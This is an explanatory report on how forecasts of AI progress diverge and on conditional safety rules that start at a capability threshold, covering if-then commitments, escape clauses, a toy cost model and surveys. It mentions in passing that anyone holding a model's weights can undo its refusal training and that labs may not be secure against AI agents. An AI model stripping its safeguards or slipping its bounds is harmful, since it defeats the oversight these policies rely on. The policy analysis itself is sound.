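# Disagreement about the speed of AI progress, and safety measures that apply only past a capability threshold

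## What people disagree about when they disagree about the speed of AI progress

Forecasters, AI researchers and company executives disagree by decades about when artificial intelligence will be able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Those who expect such systems within a few years often want governments and AI companies to act now, while those who expect them around the middle of the century or later often regard the same actions as costly and premature. One proposal is for both sides to agree now on safety measures that start only when AI systems reach a stated level of ability, so they would not need to agree on a date.

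In this debate, a person's *timeline* is their forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. People with short timelines expect AI to be able to do nearly all human cognitive work within about ten years, while those with long timelines expect this only after several decades, if ever. Many forecasts fall between the two.

The proposed rule works like a hosepipe ban. In spring, a water company announces that the ban will begin if the reservoir falls below 40 per cent. A gardener who expects a wet summer and a neighbour who expects a drought can both accept this without agreeing about the weather. In AI policy, the 40 per cent mark corresponds to a *capability threshold*, a level of AI capability, fixed in advance, at which a measure takes effect. The ban corresponds to a *conditional policy*, which people agree on now but which takes effect only if AI reaches the threshold. An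 *unconditional measure* would be like a ban that starts today, however full the reservoir is. Even in a wet year, somebody has to keep reading the gauge, and the expense of doing so is the conditional rule's *standing cost*. If the remedy is a new pipeline that takes three years to build (its *lead time*), the company has to start digging well before the reservoir falls to 40 per cent.

Several AI companies have already written rules of this kind for themselves in published policies called frontier safety frameworks, which tie stronger safeguards to particular dangerous capabilities. But AI has no capability measure that everyone trusts. Language models drafted most of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that the researchers directed and checked. The report advises against using AI milestones to trigger responses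 automatically, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people dispute their significance once they are reached. AI systems have already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, but no single one of these milestones changed policy dramatically.

### How far apart the forecasts are

The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their companion forecast, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There’s No Time*,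 gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Mowshowitz is a little more cautious and puts the chance of the automated researcher arriving in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent.

These numbers move fast. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, Daniel Kokotajlo had just brought forward his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. (An AI company with an Automated Coder would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.) Some of the movement comes from how sensitive the method is to its inputs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, worked mainly from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version of their model the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially,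 so the waiting time is

*t* = *d* × log₂[(*U*₁ − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1)]

where *U*₀ is uplift today, *U*₁ is uplift when the Automated Coder arrives, and *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2, 20 and five months. That makes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which lands in spring 2028. Today's uplift is the shaky number. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, on the strength of a study by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do. With 1.04 in place of 2, the formula gives about 44 months and a date in spring 2030.

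The forecasters shortened their timelines again in November, mainly because of a new METR report. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had let METR examine internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that Anthropic's extensive redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work.

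The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite lesson from figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs in real work inside their companies. Naam finds that work far messier than the tests behind the forecasts. The length of the tasks OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's measurements implied. Naam uses little if any Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not published the same detail. To some extent the two sides are describing different companies, and an outsider has no good way to reconcile their accounts.

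The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. It used a demanding definition, under which AI must outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Both years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. Someone who held both of the median expert's answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40 per cent.

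Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from volunteers, falls between these groups. On 26 July 2026, its forecasts were October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a weaker version. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's central date for AGI was near 2070 as recently as 2020. They also warn that Metaculus has to use verifiable criteria, which sets a lower bar than many definitions of AGI and probably makes its dates earlier.

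Differences of definition explain only some of this spread. Automating all white-collar work is about as high a bar as the institute's AGI, and the AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds of happening before 2028. Timing explains a little more, since the institute's panel answered in April and May, half a year before METR's report. The rest looks like real disagreement, and track records do little to resolve it. In an analysis of 95 past AI predictions, cited by Sarma and colleagues, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. In a forecasting exercise that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests by the widest margin of any group. That is some reason to discount their late dates, though high test scores fall far short of AGI.

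### Four disagreements that share a name

Suppose a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Sarma and colleagues point out that both may be right, because the computer scientist is forecasting when a capability first exists and the economist is forecasting when it changes the economy. People call both forecasts "timelines", and they often use the word for two further questions as well, about the speed of later progress and about danger.

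The dispute over when a capability will arrive is largely about whether present methods can reach it with more computing power and data. One reason to think they can is that performance has improved in a regular way as both have grown by several orders of magnitude. Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun reply that language models lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan, so making them bigger will not be enough. Data may also run short, and one estimate is that developers will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from how well much larger models do on tasks unlike anything in their training, since both camps expect ordinary test scores to keep rising.

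People also disagree about how fast progress will go once AI systems do most of the work of developing further AI systems, which is called *automated AI research*. Each generation could then speed up the next. People who expect a fast takeoff think this could compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a company and out of public view. "Slow" is a relative term here, since the researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Others expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to put a decade or more between automated research and AI far beyond human ability. Someone with a long timeline can still expect a takeoff of weeks. If they are right, a policy that starts at the threshold would leave almost no time to act.

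People also disagree about how quickly AI will be adopted. American factories took up electricity two to four decades before it raised productivity across the sector, and in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and very capable systems might help remove the obstacles to their own use. A 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues suggests how long adoption could lag behind capability. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Some of that 69-year gap may be due to wording, since answers to such surveys vary considerably with how the question is phrased.

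People can agree on every other question about AI progress and still disagree about how dangerous it is. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts still differed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. Two officials who accept the same forecasts may also weigh security against innovation differently. A system well short of general intelligence might still help someone attack a computer network or design a pathogen, so a late date for AGI does not imply that the near term is safe. The harm would depend on practical barriers and on whether defenders gain as much as attackers.

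A capability threshold replaces a date, so it directly addresses only the first of these disputes. Two people can agree on the level and how to test for it but still disagree about whether reaching it calls for any response.

### The measures at stake

A common argument for acting early is that the costs are lopsided. If very capable AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, governments will merely have hired experts and built testing laboratories ahead of time. Sarma and colleagues set this against a reply they take seriously: premature rules have costs that nobody can count, because nobody sees the research that never began, and the lopsidedness argument, pushed far enough, would justify almost any precaution. The force of that reply depends on the measure. In rough order of cost:

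- Transparency means that companies disclose what their systems can do and what has gone wrong. It is cheap enough that a long timeline gives only a weak reason to oppose it, whereas someone who expects automated researchers in 2027 wants outsiders to see in now, because most of the relevant work happens inside a few companies.
- Testing means examining systems for dangerous abilities, ideally before release. On a short timeline an annual assessment is too slow to inform decisions; on a long one there is a case for waiting until the tests improve, as the leading ones often stop being informative within two years.
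- Security covers both protecting models from thieves and keeping AI agents inside their permitted bounds. The AI Futures Project judged in August that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was yet secure against current AI agents, which is alarming if the decisive systems are a year away and much less so if there are decades in which to fix it.
- Licensing would require a government's permission to train or release certain systems. A person with a long timeline sees years of compliance costs, heaviest for start-ups and developers of open models, before the systems that would justify the licence exist.
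- A pause would stop development of the most capable systems altogether, and *pacing* would deliberately limit its speed. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, on the explicit ground that the automated researcher may arrive in 2027. Someone who expects it in 2050 has no such reason to stop this year, and would be giving up the benefits of better AI in the meantime.

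Lawmakers could make most of these unconditional or attach them to a threshold. Some testing would have to be unconditional, because without it nobody would know that a system had reached the threshold. Lead time is a problem for the costlier measures. A licensing office needs a statute, a budget and staff who understand the technology, and Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest credible timelines many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. Someone who expects the decisive systems in 2027 might therefore reject a conditional licence, because AI could cross the threshold before the office opened.

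## Why people with different forecasts could accept the same conditional rule

The idea that one rule could suit people with opposed expectations entered AI policy in September 2023 with METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been advising several organisations on these policies, an early form of frontier safety framework. In such a policy, a company would state how capable a model it could handle safely with its current protections and how it would respond to more dangerous abilities, up to pausing development until its protections were adequate.

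METR hoped that tying companies' decisions to test results would appeal to two groups. One thinks AI could be extremely dangerous and wants something like a moratorium. The other thinks it is too early to worry about catastrophic abilities, and that developers need to build more advanced systems to understand the threats at all. The groups disagree about the danger at least as much as about the timing. Under such a rule, development should stop where dangerous abilities appear and continue where the worries prove overblown, though METR added that this holds only if the tests are accurate enough.

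Some readers feared that METR was offering conditional pauses as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate worldwide pause if one were possible. METR edited the text a month later to rule out that reading and said it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, had helped METR develop the idea. Karnofsky (2023), in *We’re Not Ready*, put the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10 per cent and thought that adequate protections could not be ready by then. If it were up to him, the world would have paused at once. He doubted that he could build a coalition for that, because he saw three groups who disagreed with him:

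- people who think the risks are far off, far-fetched or ridiculous;
- people who think the risks may be real and soon, but that researchers will solve them in time, partly by studying more advanced systems;
- people who think the risks are real and soon but may be small, so that it matters more for the United States to stay ahead of other countries.

Karnofsky argued that all three groups should support a pause under stated conditions, and he called responsible scaling policies a "robustly good compromise". Only the first group disagrees with him about timing. The second should find the rule little burden, because it expects the safeguards to be ready anyway. The third is harder to win over, since a pause could take away the lead it cares about most.

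He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. A reader asked how much these ties explained his preference for conditional policies over an immediate pause. Later proposals for pauses directly addressed the dispute over which approach was better.

Karnofsky's September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, applies the argument directly to disagreement about dates. He called these promises *if-then commitments*. If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place or delay the model. He thought such a commitment could be an appealing compromise between people who expect the capability imminently and people who expect it very late, if ever, because the first group would expect it to bring important safeguards soon, while the second would expect it to require little more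 than running tests.

### An example: expert advice on weapons

Karnofsky examines in detail the danger of an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and few of those people would want to. A widely available model that supplied the expertise would greatly increase the number who could try.

The rule starts with a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. A model crosses the tripwire if it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10 per cent. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The primer doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic. Three months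 later, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

If a model crosses the threshold, its developer may release it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also store the model so that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not release or keep the model. In practice, it would probably have to pause earlier, when it saw warning signs.

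The hard part is finding out whether a model has crossed the threshold. The ideal experiment would have novices try to make and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody could run it. Researchers could instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty using a harmless substitute, though this would be slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the AI over chat, see where the advice helps most, and build quick automated tests from the transcripts. In 2024 most testers used simpler tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. These are much easier than the real task, so although a low score is reassuring, a high score is only weak evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals" for when models pass the easy tests. These are the hardest tests that anyone could in principle use for decisions. In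 one, the model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon.

Testers can miss an ability that better prompting or further training would reveal, or credit a model with an ability when it is only reciting memorised answers. Karnofsky therefore allows a buffer, so that the safeguards start when tests suggest the threshold is near. In its first policy, for example, Anthropic planned a test for every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods) and a margin wide enough for a sixfold increase.

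### The limitations and the escape clause

Karnofsky concedes that people at both ends of the spectrum may reject this compromise. Those who think the risks are huge and imminent are unlikely to find the framework cautious enough, because testers will probably never be able to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous ability. Some people at the other end think nobody can usefully weigh an innovation's benefits against its drawbacks in advance.

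He also warns that the method is immature. If extremely dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years, he writes, if-then commitments may help, but nobody should assume they will be good enough by then to contain those capabilities. This is a problem because the people who expect the capabilities that soon should benefit most from the compromise. Companies have kept revising their policies since (METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's at version 3.1), and Karnofsky reassessed the approach in 2026.

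Another limitation is that the rule suits discrete, preventable catastrophes but fits poorly with harms that build up from many small incidents. The dangers that get attention today may also turn out to be the wrong ones, although some safeguards, such as strong security for model weights, would help against many threats. Forecasts also affect the choice of thresholds. One of Karnofsky's criteria for a good tripwire is that the capability might emerge relatively soon, and people with different timelines will disagree about which capabilities meet it. His six candidates include the ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. The AI Futures Project expects that capability within about a year, but it is the candidate that people with long timelines have most reason to leave out.

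The most serious limitation is enforcement. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies racing for large commercial opportunities, and he thinks the framework will eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. Until then, careless companies may rush ahead of careful ones that slow down. To reduce that risk, he suggests an *escape clause* that lets a company stop complying if someone outside the commitment is close to building more capable models.

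METR's sample wording is more demanding. The company must have strong reason to think others are going ahead with comparably dangerous models, and have exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. It must then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own development is no longer safe, and work with governments on limits that would bind every developer.

An escape clause makes the rule easier to accept for people who fear falling behind a rival. But it makes the rule less valuable to people with short timelines, because they tend to expect several developers to approach the threshold at about the same time, which is when a company would use the clause. In 2024 Karnofsky thought this situation was "hopefully not imminent", because a few developers were ahead and had shown interest in such commitments.

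### Bets, and agreements without shared reasons

Negotiators have long used the same device, which they call a *contingent contract*. *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, gives the example of a builder who promises to finish an extension in two months and a customer who doubts it. They can agree on a 5 per cent bonus if the work is on time and a 5 per cent penalty if it is late. The builder expects to earn the bonus and the customer expects the penalty to lower the price, so neither has to persuade the other.

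Max Bazerman and James Gillespie made the general case for contingent contracts in a 1999 *Harvard Business Review* article, "Betting on the Future". Two parties who are each confident in their own prediction often fail to reach a deal, but a contingent contract lets them base one on their disagreement. David Lax and James Sebenius treat writing such contracts as part of deal design, in which negotiators should rework terms that do not offer enough to every side. Negotiators do not always do this, and Kray, Thompson and Lind (2005) argue in *It's a Bet!* that they are most likely to find a contingent agreement when they thoroughly explore how to build on their differences.

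One danger is that the other party knows more. Guhan Subramanian of Harvard warns that a sceptical homeowner may be misinformed and pay a bonus for work that was always going to be on time. Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982) model this problem formally in *Don't Bet on It*. Suppose two people start from the same prior probabilities and differ only because each has seen different evidence. If one is willing to take a bet, the other learns something about the first person's evidence. Under the paper's assumptions, discussing the bet reveals enough to make it unacceptable.

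An AI company is in the builder's position, since it knows more about its models than outsiders do. If it readily promises to stop at some capability threshold, outsiders may suspect that it doesn't expect to get there soon, or that it expects to be the one who decides whether the threshold has been reached. Still, the theorem probably does not rule out agreement on AI. People who have exchanged arguments for months still disagree about its risks, which suggests that they did not start from the same priors. Also, a safeguard that prevents a catastrophe benefits everyone, unlike a bet, which one side must lose.

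Contingent contracts work for disagreements that events will settle, such as whether the extension will be finished in two months. But people who accept the same AI rule may also disagree about why it matters, and events may never settle that. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term *incompletely theorized agreement* for cases where people agree on what to do without agreeing on the reasons. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied this idea to the split between researchers who focus on present harms from AI, such as biased algorithms, and those who focus on more advanced future systems. That split overlaps only partly with the one over timelines, but the reasoning applies to both.

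Stix and Maas recommend agreements that people can support for different reasons, for cases where a dispute looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a past success and compare the idea to John Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which people with incompatible moral doctrines support the same principles of justice. They suggest that both camps in AI could support controls on military uses or on disinformation, though for different reasons.

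They also see three weaknesses. The agreement can be brittle, because the parties have never worked out how far it extends. It is a stopgap, and may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to something better. It may also settle on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which everyone can endorse but which is too vague to apply. They therefore want agreements to name concrete policies, such as a certification scheme with listed safety tests.

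Stix and Maas admit that their approach assumes the problem is urgent, and that others could contest this. People with long timelines often dispute that urgency. Agreement on a conditional rule is also brittle. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that the most valuable step was to agree that a pause needs preparing for at all, and that people could revise the conditions afterwards. A sceptic who reads this may conclude that the other side sees the modest first rule as a way to get a stricter one.

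### Two people and one rule

A simple calculation shows how much two people's forecasts can differ while both still accept the conditional rule. Suppose they disagree only about *p*, the chance that AI crosses the threshold during the period the rule covers. They agree that if it does, safeguards would prevent harm worth *H* = 100. Introducing the safeguards costs *K* = 20 if done today, however AI develops, and *C* = 20 if done at the threshold. The conditional rule also has a standing cost of *c* = 1 for tests and reports. The numbers are invented for illustration.

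The unconditional measure is worth having if

*pH* > *K*

and the conditional one if

*p*(*H* − *C*) > *c*.

A person with *p* = 0.6 expects a net gain of 40 from acting now and 47 from the conditional rule, which requires the safeguards only if AI crosses the threshold. A person with *p* = 0.05 expects to lose 15 by acting now but to gain 3 from the conditional rule. Both would accept the conditional rule, but only the first would accept acting now. Anyone who puts *p* above 1.25 per cent expects to gain from the conditional rule, while only people who put it above 20 per cent expect to gain from acting now.

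People at either extreme would still reject the rule. At *p* = 0.01, the expected benefit is 0.8, less than the standing cost of 1, so only cheaper testing would persuade that person. Someone with *p* above 0.95 would rather act now, because they will almost certainly have to pay for the safeguards anyway and can save the cost of the tests.

The value of *p* depends on how long the rule lasts. Someone who expects AGI around 2050 might put *p* close to zero for a three-year rule. That person would have more reason to accept a longer rule, but its standing cost would also be higher. At 0.2 a year, the cost is 1 over five years and 6 over thirty. A lower threshold would also raise everyone's *p*, though it would usually avert less harm.

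The next table changes the assumptions about preparation and testing. Each figure is the person's expected net gain compared with having no rule.

| Case | Person at *p* = 0.6 | Person at *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 40 | −15 |
| Conditional rule, as above | 47 | 3 |
| Safeguards need years of preparation, paid for in advance (*c* = 6) | 42 | −2 |
| Preparation waits for the threshold, and the late safeguards avert half the harm | 17 | 0.5 |
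| Tests miss 20% of crossings, with a 5% chance of a false alarm | 37 | 1.25 |
| Wider buffer: tests miss 5% of crossings, with a 20% chance of a false alarm | 43 | −1 |

The two people disagree when safeguards take a long time to prepare. If they prepare in advance, the standing cost rises to 6 and the person with the 0.05 forecast no longer accepts the rule. If they wait, that person still narrowly accepts it, but the safeguards arrive late and the person with the 0.6 forecast would much rather act now. This is a serious problem for AI. Karnofsky thought in 2023 that adequate information security could take years to build, and that even decades might not be enough for the research needed to keep advanced systems under control. METR similarly said that the protections needed for AI that could automate AI research might depend on advances in basic science that nobody can schedule, in which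 case a company might have to commit to an indefinite pause.

In a private negotiation, the person at 0.6 could ease this by paying the other person 3 towards the preparation, which would leave both better off than with no rule. Governments could do something similar by making the companies closest to the threshold pay for the preparation. They could also begin with preparation that is useful even if AI progress stalls, such as better protection against hackers, because only part of its cost belongs in *c*.

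Test errors affect each person differently. If tests detect a crossing with probability *q*, the value of the rule becomes *pq*(*H* − *C*) − *c*. Once *q* falls below about 0.85, the person at 0.6 prefers to act now. The person at 0.05 has less to fear from a missed crossing and accepts the rule until *q* falls to 0.25. False alarms matter more to the person at 0.05, because they trigger the safeguards when AI has not crossed the threshold, which is the outcome that person expects. Even if the tests never missed a crossing, a false-alarm rate of about 16 per cent would be enough to make that person reject the rule.

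METR wrote in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warnings without constant false alarms. A wider buffer does not remove this tension. In the table, it makes the rule acceptable again to the person whose forecast is 0.6, but the person whose forecast is 0.05 no longer accepts it. An escape clause has much the same effect as a missed crossing. If tests catch 95 per cent of crossings but the company invokes the clause one time in five, the safeguards start in only 76 per cent of the cases that need them, which is too few for the person at 0.6 to prefer the rule to acting now.

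Someone who thinks the safeguards avert less harm than they cost (*H* is below *C*) will reject the rule at any value of *p*, even if they expect AI to cross the threshold tomorrow. Karnofsky's third group may be in this position, if they see the danger as small and the losses from falling behind as large. Some of the most pessimistic people may be too, because they expect a catastrophe that company safeguards cannot prevent and so give *H* a low value.

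Agreement between people with different forecasts therefore depends on several conditions:

- Both must think that the safeguards avert more harm than they cost.
- The standing cost, including any preparation that has to start early, must be low enough for the person with the lowest *p*.
- Tests must miss few enough crossings to satisfy the person with the highest *p*, and raise few enough false alarms to satisfy the person with the lowest.
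- Both must believe that the safeguards will really start when the tests indicate a crossing, and in time to work.

Even when all of these hold, one of the two may expect better terms by waiting. Horowitz and Quiggin (1992), in *Consensus And Disagreement On The Probability Of Global Warming*, modelled this for countries that disagree about how fast the climate is warming. The countries can keep an agreement to cut emissions by equal percentages, which is inefficient but easy to revise, or switch to tradeable permits, which make the same cuts more cheaply but are hard to change later. The country with the middle estimate sets the size of the cuts. Every other country expects new evidence to bring the middle estimate into line with its own.

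The benefit of waiting grows with the square of a country's distance from the middle, while the loss from waiting grows only in proportion to that distance. So when the middle country is undecided, both the less worried countries and the much more worried ones refuse to switch. Horowitz and Quiggin call this an "alliance of the extremes". They say their derivation is approximate, but they think the logic applies wherever people disagree strongly about the consequences of an inflexible policy.

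People with different forecasts may each see a reason to delay agreeing on a rule. Someone who expects automated AI research in 2027 may think that a year of alarming progress will build support for a stricter rule, while someone who expects it in 2060 may think that a year of disappointing progress will end the demand for any rule. A conditional policy partly avoids this problem, because its safeguards start only when there is evidence that AI has reached the threshold. But people still have to choose the threshold and the safeguards now. They will find this easier if they can revise both later, although that freedom makes the rule less valuable to anyone who expects AI to reach the threshold soon and wants the other parties firmly bound by then.

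## Surveys: does expecting AI sooner raise support for safety measures?

If forecasts drive the disagreement about AI policy, people who expect advanced AI soon should be more likely than others to support safeguards now. The most direct experiment on the question found almost no sign of this among the American public. Many surveys ask people both when they expect advanced AI and what they want done about it, but hardly any report whether the two answers are correlated.

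### An experiment with three dates

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read forecasts that "transformative AI" would bring job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060, with a different year for each group, and a control group read no date. All four groups then answered questions about jobs and policy. Because assignment was random, any systematic difference between the groups' answers should come from the text. The study later appeared in *The Journal of Politics*, and UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) outlines it.

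According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), each text described experts who thought that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including limits on automation, retraining, a universal basic income and more money for AI research.

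Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more worried, and did not raise support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups, people who had read any forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

Of the three dates, only 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss when each was tested separately. Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found that date more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. If so, campaigners who publicise very short timelines may be using the forecasts that persuade the fewest people. The 2060 result may also be luck, since three comparisons at the usual 5 per cent level have up to about a one-in-seven chance of at least one false positive.

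How large an effect could the experiment have missed? If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, the standard error of the difference between two such groups is

√(0.25/610 + 0.25/610) ≈ 2.9 percentage points.

The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an 8-point shift in support, which is about 2.8 times its standard error, but it could easily have missed a shift of three or four points.

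A bigger limitation is that the texts barely changed when people themselves expected the job losses to come. The effect of a text on policy support is roughly

(change in expected date) × (change in support per year of expected date).

If expecting AI ten years sooner raised support for a measure by 10 points, a text that brought people's expectations forward by only two years would raise support by 2 points, and a study of this size would usually miss that. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a short text about when AI will arrive does little to change policy views, but much weaker evidence about people who have believed in short timelines for years. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how credible people find expert forecasts, and that a single survey cannot follow people's views over time.

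The policies also matter because they dealt with work and research funding, and none addressed catastrophic risk. Someone who expects advanced AI soon might want outside testing of AI models but have no view on a basic income. Many people's opinions about a basic income probably have little to do with AI.

The result fits earlier work. Zhang found in a 2022 paper that the threat of automation does not change policy preferences, and Menon and Zhang place their result in a wider literature in which making a risk feel closer does not necessarily increase support for reducing it.

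### Surveys that report the two answers separately

The Sentience Institute's 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked Americans when they expected advanced AI and which policies they supported. The median respondent expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. The survey didn't define these terms, and respondents were probably guessing at what some of them meant, since the median forecast for AGI was three years earlier than the one for human-level AI. In the same survey, 69 per cent supported a six-month pause in AI development, 63 per cent a ban on AGI smarter than humans, and 64 per cent a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems.

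The institute reasons that if people expect these systems within five years, policymakers should expect more public support for legislation. That may be right, but separate totals for timelines and support cannot show it. If 69 per cent of respondents support a pause and we split them at the median date, support in the short-timeline half could be anywhere between 38 and 100 per cent, with the other half making up the difference. The totals are therefore consistent with short timelines greatly raising support, greatly lowering it or making no difference.

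Someone with the individual survey answers could quickly check whether people who expect AI sooner are more likely to support safety measures. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) comes close. It uses data on 1,099 AIMS respondents to examine what predicts support for slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it. The paper finds that trust and perceived risk predict support after controlling for factors such as political orientation, education and exposure to AI, but it does not test whether how soon respondents expect AI also predicts support.

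A larger poll has the same gap. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 49 per cent expected superhuman AI within five years and 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development. Even if everyone in the first group supported heavy regulation, at least 24 per cent of the sample must have supported it without expecting superhuman AI that soon.

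The polling firm's own report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), breaks down support for regulation by party, age, income, education, occupation and use of AI, but not by when respondents expect advanced AI to arrive. The nearest substitute is a comparison of respondents by their scores on a quiz about what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 77 per cent expected someone to develop superhuman AI, compared with 54 per cent of low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to consider the danger of losing control of AI a good reason not to develop it (77 per cent compared with 52). We would expect this pattern if short timelines raised support for safety measures, but it is weak evidence, because the first question didn't ask when superhuman AI would come, and knowing more about AI could explain both answers.

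In Sweden the public is much more sceptical. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 took part. Only 28.4 per cent thought AI would ever lead to machines that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and most of them expected this to take more than 20 years. Oddly, a larger share (33.9 per cent) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. The survey had no policy question, so it cannot show whether these expectations are related to support for safety measures. That is a pity, because people who answer "never" are the hardest to win over to a conditional rule, since they may object to even a small burden before the threshold is reached.

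Officials and specialists are closer to the decisions, but surveys of them have the same limitation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023. Support for government regulation rose from 56 to 74 per cent between the two. The researchers asked what effects the officials expected AI to have between 2025 and 2050, not when they expected a capability to arrive. Democrats and Republicans differed more over policy than over those effects, so expectations alone probably do not explain the officials' policy views.

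In 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. The median respondent's best guess for AGI in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) was 2032. Of the 42 who completed the cybersecurity questions, 93 per cent (all but about three) favoured mandatory rules to reduce the risks from AI in that field, so there was almost no disagreement that timelines could explain. Security experts may consider these measures worthwhile at any plausible date for AGI. The institute has invited other researchers to analyse its data, so someone could still check whether forecasts matter for the questions on which respondents were more divided.

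Survey results hint that AI researchers can forecast late dates and still support modest safety measures. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast was 2047, and 70 per cent of respondents wanted more research on minimising AI's risks. The Sentience Institute cites both figures, but again as separate totals. No expert survey seems to have compared respondents' individual timelines with their support for licensing, pauses or mandatory testing, the measures for which timelines should matter most.

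### Has anyone polled a conditional rule against an unconditional one?

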